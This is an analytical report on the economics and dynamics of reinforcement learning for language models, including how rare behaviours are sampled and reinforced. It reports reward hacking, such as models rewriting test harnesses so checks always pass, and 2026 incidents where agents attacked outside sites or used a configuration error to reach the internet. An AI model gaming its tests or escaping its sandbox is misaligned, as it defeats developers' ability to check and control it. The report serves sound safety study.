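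Ord also connected the poor returns to how little a model can learn from one long rollout. In pretraining, the model sees the correct answer for every token it predicts. A rollout graded right or wrong produces only one grade, however long it is, and that grade carries at most one bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in 16 attempts, the average grade carries about 0.34 bits, and at once in 1,000 it carries about 0.01. A 10,000-token rollout therefore provides at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Ord estimated that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

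### What Epoch AI and other critics answered

One critic pointed out that low information cannot by itself explain a shallow slope. If RL needed a constant 10,000 times more compute to learn the same amount, its curve would shift right on a logarithmic axis but climb just as steeply. Ord accepted that his explanation didn't predict quite the right shape and suggested adding the growth in rollout length. DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero shows responses growing roughly linearly from 500 to about 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. A score that gains a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in steps would then climb half as fast when plotted against compute.

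Ord warned that this calculation relies on some large assumptions. The critic agreed with the arithmetic but had earlier guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, where Ord's figures imply three times as many. The critic's guess implies that a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, rather than a million times more. A developer could also reduce the penalty by keeping rollouts short, though that would rule out many of the long tasks it wants the model to learn.

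Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replied that Ord's evidence about RL scaling was thin, because he had read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers. It also expected better methods to have made RL more efficient since o1 and o3, because OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute while RL was a small part of training costs. As an example of a better method, it cited the ScaleRL study, in which the improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

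ScaleRL is good evidence that the slope depends on the training recipe. It gives little reason to expect returns to stay high at large scale, because its curves flattened within 100,000 GPU-hours and its runs were probably far smaller than o3's.

Epoch AI's second point was that the cost of reaching any given ability falls quickly, by an estimated factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. Ord had argued that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so developers must pay for the gain again every time somebody uses the model. Epoch AI agreed that this is often true of new abilities. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to do the same. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell to about a third, equivalent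 to a fivefold fall per year. Epoch AI added that smaller models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so part of the fall may not carry over to ordinary work.

Other critics objected that RL lets a model do tasks that an older model couldn't finish with any amount of inference. Ord agreed and said most of RL's benefit came from this, but he considered it a reason to expect high running costs. A consumer who pays about $1 a day for a chatbot might pay $10, he thought, but not $1,000. Companies could then no longer pay for each round of scaling out of the revenue from the previous one. He also conceded that a sentence in his essay about RL "nearing its effective limit" sounded stronger than he intended. He does not expect developers to stop scaling RL, and in one rough calculation the best mix was 100 times more RL for every 10,000 times more inference.

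Ord's warning about diminishing returns is more convincing than his numbers. The millionfold figure comes from multiplying two uncertain conversions, and the charts behind it cover one maths competition and models from 2024 and early 2025. Low returns haven't stopped developers so far. Cursor scaled RL twentyfold for Composer 1.5 a few months after the essay appeared. RL also teaches skills that a model could hardly learn from ordinary text, such as working through a long software project with tools, so developers may keep scaling it despite low returns.

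### Tasks and time

More RL compute is useful only if models have suitable problems to train on. In his forecast, Josh You warned that these are limited and that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied ones. He also doubted whether training on maths and code would carry over well to fields where answers are harder to check.

The number of tasks may not have to grow as fast as compute. In the rough estimates for R1-Zero and a frontier run, each tenfold increase in compute produced only about 3.5 times as many rollouts. If that pattern holds, fourfold annual growth in compute would mean about 2.1 times as many rollouts each year. A developer that wanted to keep the number of attempts per task constant would then have to roughly double its number of tasks every year.

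Checking the tasks may be harder than producing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was creating RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks, faster than its systems could vet them. People had to judge each environment the automated checks flagged, and flawed ones accumulated. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks and rewards the model could get by cheating.

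A flawed environment wastes more compute as runs grow, and it can also spoil the model. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of an RL run after finding signs of reward hacking. The company acknowledges that some bad environments still get through, partly because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic has built a good deal of automated checking, and better checking would ease this limit, but extra GPUs alone won't remove it because human judgment is still needed.

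Some tasks also take a fixed amount of time. More chips let a developer run more copies of a coding task at once, but they don't make a test suite finish sooner. RL improves a model in rounds, each building on the ones before. If every update waited for a software engineering rollout of 93 minutes, the median at Microsoft AI, a 60-day run would have room for about 930 rounds. With day-long tasks it would have room for 60, and with week-long tasks, eight. Software that updates the model while rollouts are still running helps, but a long rollout then starts under one version of the model and ends under a much later one.

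Real-world tasks are even harder to run in parallel. A developer can't restart a laboratory experiment or a customer negotiation 16 times from the same starting point so that GRPO can compare the attempts. It can build a simulation instead, but the model may then learn skills that work only in the simulation. These limits probably matter little for maths and short coding tasks, but they will matter more as developers move towards projects that last for days.

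### The supply of chips

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The world total roughly tripled that year. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their share reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. By then, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production allows.

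The large cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective a year. Together, these rates would increase the supply of compute about 2.2 times a year, and Epoch AI puts the plausible range at two to three times. Once the leading developers use most of that supply, they could keep increasing their compute fourfold a year only if the industry more than doubled its spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

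OpenAI's plans suggest that growth will slow somewhat. It expects its data centres to draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, power capacity would grow about 2.5 times a year, after tripling in each of the previous two years. Computing power grows faster than electrical power because newer chips do more work per watt.

RL and serving customers use the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026. A company that can sell every token it generates gives up revenue when it assigns chips to RL.

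On the other hand, developers can move compute between research uses. If final training runs take about 10% of research compute, as in Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI, raising that share to 20% would double the compute available for a final RL stage without new chips. A developer can do this only a few times, because the experiments that determine what goes into the final run also need compute. Moving compute from pretraining to RL has a limit too. Once RL takes half of a training run, taking the rest would only double it, and in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments the best RL share was well below 100%.

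### The pauses of 2026

Safety incidents interrupted RL at both OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026. Most of the work has since resumed.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August and reported that the largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after tightening the security of the training environment, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold at the start of September.

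KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported a second pause later that month, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. RL training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. It also barred internet access during training, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

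Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after its models broke into outside systems during security tests. By 31 August it had resumed most of its RL, but some environments remained paused pending human review, and others pending an improved monitoring system. The company gave no date for restarting them.

On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident caused the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale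 research will continue during the pretraining delay. Anthropic could spend the spare compute on further RL for existing models, but RL on the new model will start later.

Interruptions of this length make little difference to a fast-growing total. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If they delayed all of its RL compute growth by that much, at fourfold growth a year the company would have about 9% less RL compute on a given date. A six-week delay would leave it with about 15% less. Monitoring has a more lasting effect. OpenAI estimates that it takes 20% of the inference compute it covers, so if generating rollouts takes two-thirds of the GPU time in an RL run, monitoring adds about 13% to the run's compute. Longer pauses or legal limits on training would have a much larger effect, but neither company has announced one for RL.

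### Three growth rates

These rates are for the RL compute used to train a leading developer's largest model. They include growth from faster chips as well as from additional ones, so GPU-hours would grow more slowly.

| Case | Growth per year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| Middle | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| High | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

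The low rate is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for growth in the world's AI compute. It would apply if the leading developers could no longer increase their share of the world's chips. It could apply sooner if they used more of their chips to serve paying customers or found that RL returns were as poor as Ord believes. Safety delays and a shortage of well-checked environments would also slow growth.

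The middle rate assumes that RL keeps a constant share of total compute, and that the total grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. It is the best-supported rate for the next year or two, since forecasts for 2026 and Anthropic's spending both point to it. It is less certain after about 2028, when the leading developers could be using a large share of the world's AI chips.

The high rate would roughly continue the earlier jumps, though more slowly than the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 in four months. With total compute growing fourfold a year, a developer would also have to increase the share going to the final RL stage 2.5-fold every year. It could do that in the first year by raising RL from 50% to 85% of the final run and the final run from 10% to 15% of research compute. After two years, final runs would need about 31% of research compute even if they were entirely RL.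 A third year would require about 78%, leaving little for experiments.

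## How rare can a behaviour be and still be sampled and reinforced?

In a run of 5 million rollouts, roughly the size of R1-Zero's, a behaviour that could occur on any prompt will probably appear at least once if its starting probability is at least 1 in 1.7 million per rollout. To become common, it would probably have to start out far more frequent, at about 1 in 50,000 if each rewarded appearance raises its odds by 1%. Attempts that show the behaviour also have to score better than other attempts at the same prompts, because RL does not reinforce a behaviour just because it appears often.

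### The sampling threshold

If a behaviour has probability p in one rollout, the chance that N independent rollouts all lack it is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one appearance is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−pN), where pN is the expected number of appearances. For a 95% chance of at least one appearance, e^(−pN) must equal 0.05, which happens when pN is about 3, so the sampling threshold is about 3/N. A behaviour with p = 1/N appears once on average but has only a 63% chance of appearing at all, because some runs contain it more than once and others never.

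For 5 million rollouts, 3/N is 6 in 10 million, or 1 in 1.7 million.

Statisticians also use the same rule in reverse, to put an upper bound on how common something is when they have never seen it. Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem in several tests. When none of the answers to a problem was correct, they put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 0.29%, which is 3 ÷ 1,024. The same bound would apply to a behaviour that a developer never saw in 1,024 samples from a model before RL. If the behaviour's true rate were 0.29%, a run of 5 million rollouts would contain nearly 15,000 examples of it.

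In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested a strategy whose sampling rate was probably far below the threshold. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. Models that saw only one method during fine-tuning mastered the matching problems in RL but made essentially no progress on the others. A model that saw both methods reached at least 95% on both types. If the reported batch size of 32 counts prompts, the longest runs contained 256,000 rollouts, which puts the sampling threshold at 1 in 85,000. A much larger run might have found the missing method.

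### Behaviours that only some prompts allow

A model can tamper with a test file only if the task has one that it can edit. If a fraction f of N rollouts have prompts that allow a behaviour, the behaviour has fN chances to appear, and the threshold for p, its probability on those prompts, becomes 3/(fN). With 5 million rollouts and f = 1%, only 50,000 rollouts allow the behaviour, and the threshold rises from 1 in 1.7 million to 1 in 17,000.

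Anthropic flagged 10% or more of environments in its 2026 review, but for several kinds of flaw, so any one kind of loophole probably had a smaller f. In the extreme case, a trick works on only one question. With R1-Zero's 26 to 67 attempts per question, such a trick would need a probability of about 4% to 11% per attempt to be likely to appear.

The probability of a behaviour can also vary widely among the prompts that allow it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) argues that deployment risk lies in the tail of this distribution, because a service handling a million queries has to account for the one-in-a-million query. Its method measures how likely each test query is to elicit a behaviour, fits a straight line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable scale, and extrapolates to a larger number of queries.

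For the sampling threshold, only the average over all rollouts matters. Suppose a behaviour has a 1% probability on one prompt in 10,000 and never occurs on the rest. Its average probability is 1 in a million, and a run of 5 million rollouts would contain about five examples, the same as if every prompt had a one-in-a-million chance. But a developer who tested the model on 100 randomly chosen prompts would have a 99% chance of missing all the prompts that matter. (An average that already includes the zeros should not be multiplied by f again.)

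### What "routinely sampled" means

A behaviour that appears once in a run is very different from one that appears every few steps. The table assumes 5 million rollouts, f = 1 and R1-Zero's batch of 512 rollouts per step.

| Prior probability | Expected appearances in the run | Chance of at least one | Steps that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | Nearly 100% | 5% |
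| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | Nearly 100% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 5 | 99% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 39% | 0.005% |

A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 turns up every two or three steps, so RL routinely samples it. At 1 in a million, about 1,950 steps pass between appearances, and each of those steps changes the model for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

### Why one appearance is not enough

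The following model is a simplification and does not come from a published source. It assumes that each rewarded appearance of a behaviour multiplies its odds (the probability that it appears divided by the probability that it doesn't) by e^d. For small d, this raises the odds by a fraction of about d, so d = 0.01 gives an increase of about 1%. The behaviour counts as common when it appears in half of the rollouts where it could occur.

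While a behaviour is rare, its odds and probability are almost equal. After k rewarded appearances the probability is about p × e^(kd), and the average wait for the next appearance is 1 divided by that number. Adding up all the waits gives the expected number of rollouts until the behaviour is common:

(1/p) × (1 + e^(−d) + e^(−2d) + …) = (1/p) ÷ (1 − e^(−d))

For small d, this is roughly 1/(pd), or about 100 million rollouts when p is one in a million and d = 0.01. The behaviour first appears after 1 million rollouts on average. In a run of 5 million rollouts, it would appear about five times, and its probability would rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 950,000.

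Most of the rollouts happen while the behaviour is still rare. Doubling the odds takes 69 appearances, and collecting them takes about 50 million rollouts. The next doubling takes 25 million. The probability reaches 1 in 100,000 after 90% of the rollouts, then climbs to one half during the last 10 million. A developer who checked a small sample of rollouts would not see the behaviour for most of the run, and would then see a sudden rise.

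Solving the formula for p gives the reinforcement threshold, 1 ÷ (fN × (1 − e^(−d))). For a run of 5 million rollouts:

| d | Rewarded appearances needed (f = 1) | Threshold with f = 1 | Threshold with f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 130 | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 0.01 | About 1,100 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.001 | About 8,500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

If d is 1 or more, a few appearances are enough to reinforce the behaviour, so the reinforcement threshold is close to the sampling threshold. If d is 0.001, the behaviour has to start out more than 300 times as common as the sampling threshold to be reinforced.

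The formula assumes that d does not depend on how rare the behaviour is, which has some theoretical support. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives approximately how one update changes the probability of a single sampled token. For a rare token, this kind of calculation gives a relative increase of one to two times the product of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the advantage, regardless of the token's own probability.

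*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) points out that low-probability tokens receive much weaker updates. That is consistent with a constant d, because raising a one-in-a-million probability by 1% adds only one in 100 million. But both calculations concern single tokens, and a behaviour may depend on many tokens spread over a long rollout. Larger batches probably also lower d, because the training software averages the pushes from all the rollouts in a batch before changing the model.

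### A behaviour has to beat its group

The model above applies only to appearances that earn a positive advantage, which requires a score above the group's average. Suppose a rare behaviour succeeds with probability q, and ordinary attempts at the same prompt succeed with probability s. In a large group, the behaviour's average advantage is:

(q − s) ÷ √(s(1 − s))

If the behaviour always succeeds, this becomes √((1 − s) ÷ s), which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives as the weight for successes under GRPO.

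| Success rate of ordinary attempts | Advantage if the behaviour always succeeds | Average advantage if it succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3.0 | +1.33 |
| 50% | +1.0 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −1.33 |

A shortcut that works half the time therefore gains ground on hard prompts and loses it on easy ones.

When q equals s, the average advantage is zero. Suppose a model restates the question before answering in 1 rollout out of 1,000, and this has no effect on whether the answer is right. In 5 million rollouts the habit appears about 5,000 times. On prompts that the model solves half the time, about half of these appearances get an advantage of +1 and half get −1, so their effects mostly cancel. If each appearance raises or lowers the log-odds of the habit by 0.01, chance would typically leave the odds up to about twice as high or half as high. This drift is tiny compared with the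 effect of 5,000 rewarded appearances, which would multiply the odds by e^50.

A behaviour that always succeeds also gets no reinforcement on prompts that every other attempt solves. For the reinforcement threshold, f should therefore include only prompts on which the behaviour is possible and scores better than the alternatives.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed the effect of relative reward in two small models (3 to 4 billion parameters). They trained the models on LeetCode programming problems and let them rewrite the function that ran the tests. Both models tried to rewrite it in a large fraction of rollouts from the first step, but most attempts failed because the rewritten tests still contained checks that the model's own code could not pass. By about step 10 the models had shifted towards solving the problems honestly. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting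 the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed, and this became the dominant behaviour.

Test rewriting was common from the start, but the version that scored badly did not persist just because it was common. Reinforcement depends on the probability of sampling the version that earns the reward, which may be much lower than the probability of the behaviour in general.

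To test whether the return to tampering depended on how well honest attempts scored, Wu and Tang gave the models easier problems. The 4-billion-parameter model then kept solving them honestly, while the weaker one still went back to tampering. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to tampering. This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcing a competing behaviour suppresses a shortcut. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds in both models, but the study used only one collection of problems, and tampering was common from the beginning.

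Relative reward also limits how far a successful behaviour spreads. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues set the share of RL problems suited to forward reasoning at 50%, 75% or 90%, the model that knew both methods ended up reasoning forwards in almost exactly the same share of its rollouts.

### Comparison with a published model

Cheng and colleagues derived almost the same growth law from a more detailed model of strategy selection, which underlies their scaling curves. In their model, a softmax formula converts numeric scores into the probability of each strategy, and RL adjusts the scores. If π is the combined probability of the working strategies, and the AI model's execution of them has stopped improving, π grows at a rate proportional to [π(1 − π)]², compared with d × π²(1 − π) per rollout in the simple model above.

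When π is small, both rates are proportional to π², so the time needed to become common is proportional to 1/π, and a strategy that starts ten times rarer takes ten times as long. For a starting probability of one in a million, the exact solution of Cheng and colleagues' equation differs from this rule by about 0.003%. The extra factor of (1 − π) in their equation slows growth near the end, as the average score catches up with that of the working strategies.

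Their equation models the average update, so it contains no sampling threshold. In the equation, the probability of a one-in-a-trillion strategy would start growing immediately, though extremely slowly. In an actual run, the strategy would not be directly reinforced until it was sampled.

Cheng and colleagues also include the penalty that keeps the model close to a reference copy, which limits how common a strategy can become. If the working strategies always succeed, their final odds equal their initial odds multiplied by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so a strategy that starts at one in a million levels off at about 2% of rollouts. With β = 0.001, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, the ceiling is too high to matter, and DeepSeek's regular replacement of the reference copy raises it further. Mroueh analysed GRPO with its normalised scores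 and found a similar limit, but with an exponent of at least about 2/β, which makes the ceiling higher. He assumes that each round finds the best possible policy, which actual training doesn't do.

Their result on competition between working strategies matters more for rare behaviour. With a very weak penalty, RL preserves the base model's ratios among strategies that the training prompts support equally. With no penalty, the model collapses onto the working strategies that were most likely at the start. If two methods always work, but one starts with a probability of 30% and the other with one in a million, the first starts 300,000 times as likely, and RL will either keep that ratio or widen it. A rare behaviour can therefore take over only on prompts where the common ones do worse.

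### When rarer behaviours can become common

The simple model overestimates the rollouts needed when a behaviour's probability can rise without the behaviour itself appearing. Suppose a strategy needs three unusual steps, each with an independent probability of 1 in 100. The full combination has a probability of 1 in a million, so it would need about 100 million rollouts at d = 0.01. But if each step is useful on its own, RL can reinforce the steps separately, and each would need only about 10,000 rollouts to become common. Raising each step's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 makes the combination a thousand times more likely. The strategy could cross the sampling threshold before any rollout has contained all three steps.

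There is some evidence that related tendencies grow before a rewarded behaviour does. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked a model that learned to pass a flawed test without solving the task properly. Sustained cheating started at about step 164, and the cheating rate eventually approached 65%. Direct probes at each checkpoint showed that the model's reasoning about how to exploit the test had increased roughly sixty steps before sustained cheating began. How it assessed its own correctness changed more than a hundred steps before the cheating. This order fits a staged build-up but doesn't prove that the earlier changes caused the cheating.

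Learning also spreads between prompts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a simulator that predicts when cheating will take over an RL run by tracking the probability of correct, cheating and other behaviour on every training prompt. After each step, one term multiplies the existing tendencies, much like e^d, and another adds to them. Both terms depend on the outcomes for the whole batch, so cheating that succeeds on one prompt can make cheating more likely on a prompt where it has never appeared.

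### When even more common behaviours fail to spread

The simple model overestimates how fast a rare behaviour grows when rewards for other behaviours lower its odds between appearances. Suppose they lower its odds by 1% every 100 steps. If each rewarded appearance raises the odds by about 1% (d = 0.01), the behaviour needs one every 100 steps to offset the loss. At 512 rollouts per step, that requires a probability of about 1 in 51,000 per rollout. Below that probability, the behaviour becomes rarer as training continues. Larger batches could help by producing more appearances per step, unless they also reduced d by the same factor.

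Several results suggest this kind of competition is common. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows that basic policy-gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs, tend to make outputs less diverse. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 solutions per question before and after RL and found that the average number of distinct methods fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the base model wrote correct programs in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of them sorted the inputs first. After RL on maths and code, all 1,024 of the model's programs ran out of time. If training can eliminate correct solutions that appeared in over a third of attempts, it can presumably eliminate much rarer behaviours.

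Grading errors also slow reinforcement, and they do the most damage on easy prompts. If a checker wrongly fails a rollout that shows the behaviour and the rest of the group fails too, all advantages are zero and the run only loses one chance to reinforce the behaviour. If the other 15 rollouts succeed, the behaviour gets an advantage of −3.87. Offsetting that would take 15 successes at +0.26, the advantage of a success in a group with a single failure.

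GRPO uses clipping to limit how much one update can change the model. Cheng and colleagues stopped rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 28%, which would cap d at roughly 0.25. DeepSeek allowed an elevenfold increase in R1's first RL stage because lower limits cut off learning for many tokens, though it warned that higher limits could make training unstable. Neither limit affects an update with d = 0.01, but both bear on whether one or two lucky appearances could make a rare behaviour common.

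### How well does the starting rate predict the outcome?

In practice, a behaviour's starting rate alone is a poor predictor of how soon it becomes common. In 325 runs, Deng and colleagues trained small Qwen models on programming problems with loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheated. Some models that cheated more before RL took longer to reach that point. With the same starting model, the timing also changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. Cheating became common sooner with more rollouts per prompt, perhaps partly because each step then contained more rollouts.

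Chance affected the timing more than the simple model predicts. With d = 0.01, the time until a rare behaviour becomes common should vary by only about 7% between identical runs. In the experiments, the median of five runs differed from the median of five others with the same settings by 23.5% on average. Either a single appearance has more influence than d = 0.01 implies, or the runs have other sources of randomness. The simulator, which takes all these settings into account, was off by only 11.3%.

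These experiments provide little evidence about very rare behaviour. The 325 runs produced more than 19.3 million rollouts, an average of about 59,000 each, so the sampling threshold in a typical run was about 1 in 20,000 even for a loophole that every prompt allowed.

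## Have rare behaviours become common during RL runs?

Rare behaviours have become common during RL runs, but where researchers measured the starting rate, it was well above one in a million. In controlled experiments, a behaviour that began in 3.5% of attempts reached nearly 100%, and one that succeeded in roughly 1 attempt in 12,000 still took hold in most runs that were long enough. Larger models have also learned new behaviours during RL, including ways of fooling the grader, but their developers rarely publish how common these were beforehand. A developer would have to draw about 3 million samples from a model before training it to have a good chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour even once.

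### Experiments that set the starting rate

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for producing one exact 14-word film quotation. They counted how often the quotation appeared in 10,000 samples from each model before and after RL. They also fine-tuned one copy of each model on a mixture in which the quotation made up a fifth of the examples, to raise the quotation's starting rate.

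| Model | Unmodified, before RL | Unmodified, after RL | Raised on purpose, before RL | Raised on purpose, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation. The two smallest models started at about a tenth of Qwen2-7B's rate and mostly failed to learn it. A rate of 0.31% is thousands of times the sampling threshold of a run like R1-Zero's, but these runs were probably far shorter. The quotation never appeared in 10,000 samples from Qwen3-8B, so its rate was probably below 0.03% but not necessarily zero, and a longer run might have found it.

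Fine-tuning on the quotation turned every failure into a success. The same caution applies to any experiment that first trains a model on text describing a behaviour. It can show that RL spreads the behaviour once the model knows about it, but it gives no evidence about how often an ordinary model would try it.

Clay and colleagues also tried giving partial credit. When they scored Qwen3-1.7B's outputs by how closely they resembled the quotation, its rate of exact matches rose to nearly 50%. They repeated the test on one competition maths problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Rewarding only the right answer raised that to 10.2%, while also rewarding five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. This is direct evidence that RL can build up a rare success in stages. However, the grader was designed for that single problem, and a copy of the model trained to avoid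 the answer never recovered it, even with partial credit.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, controlled the starting rate more closely by writing all the pretraining text themselves. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games in which a player must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The usual tool, here a key, works 80% of the time. In a few games the rule has changed and only a different tool works, so a player who has failed twice with the key does better to switch. The researchers varied how often the players in the games switched at that point, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000, and the models learned to switch at about the same rate.

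Each RL run then made 102,400 attempts. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. RL actually made the switch rarer in those runs, by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key. But the 1-in-232 switch was within reach of a longer run. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it. (The researchers counted a run as successful if the probability of switching rose by more than five percentage points on most of the nine rules they tested.)

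The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, calculated from the model before RL, could predict the outcome. Runs with about 35 expected winning groups had even odds of success, those with 10 had a one-in-ten chance, and those with 80 had a nine-in-ten chance. The 1-in-232 switch had about even odds at four times the original budget, so roughly 1 attempt in 12,000 must have switched and won at the start. That rate is much lower than 1 in 232 because few games reach the point where switching helps.

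If each rewarded appearance multiplies a behaviour's odds by a constant factor, a requirement of 35 successes means that each one raises the odds by about 3%. This simple model also predicts that the time needed would vary by only about 12% between runs. In the experiments, moving from a one-in-ten to a nine-in-ten chance took eight times as many winning groups, so luck mattered much more than the simple model predicts. Developers could not assume the same figure of 35 for a frontier run, because it changed with the learning rate, the optimiser and the model size, and the largest model tested had only 85 million parameters.

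In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for either all nine rules or none of them. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules in any attempt, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general habit from the other rules.

### The word "wait" in R1-Zero

The best-known example from a large model is the word "wait" in R1-Zero's reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. By step 4,000 the model had made about 2 million attempts. DeepSeek calls the change an "aha moment" and quotes a response in which the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait" and starts checking its steps.

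The simple model predicts this long quiet period followed by a sharp rise for a rare behaviour that earns reward. But DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length at step 8,200, at about the same time as the rise. A higher limit leaves more room for rechecking, and makes a response that includes it more likely to finish and earn its reward. DeepSeek's account doesn't include enough information to separate the two explanations, and it omits the word's starting frequency.

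"Wait" is also a poor proxy for self-checking. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "mistake", "however", "verify" and "check", and found that their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. Responses grew about 18-fold over the first 8,000 steps. If the count is per response, these words became less frequent per token. R1-Zero may therefore have been checking its work from the beginning, and RL may have lengthened its responses and changed how it phrased the checks.

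Some behaviours spread during RL although nobody meant to reward them. When DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model without a reward for keeping to one language, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding the reward stopped this but slightly reduced coding performance. Cheng and colleagues found a side effect outside maths, the subject of their RL training. Their Qwen model answered one request for a tool call correctly, then invented further conversation and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong.

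A behaviour can become more common during RL even when the reward carries no information. In a 2025 experiment, Rulin Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math random rewards and found that it wrote code in its reasoning more often. Clay and colleagues, who revisit the experiment, argue that a model's most likely responses come up most often and so collect the most reward by chance. A rise during RL is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour earned higher rewards than its alternatives, particularly if it was already common.

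### Solution methods that the base model didn't show

To look for new behaviour directly, Cheng and colleagues took 16 responses to each of 240 questions from their Qwen base model and 16 from the version trained on maths. A language model described the method in each response and grouped responses that used the same method. RL reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 487 of the 3,840 responses after RL (12.7%) used a method that appeared in none of the 16 base responses to the same question.

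Sixteen samples are too few to show that a method was new. If the base model uses a method 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that it won't appear in 16 samples. Even if the model uses it 17% of the time, that chance is 5%.

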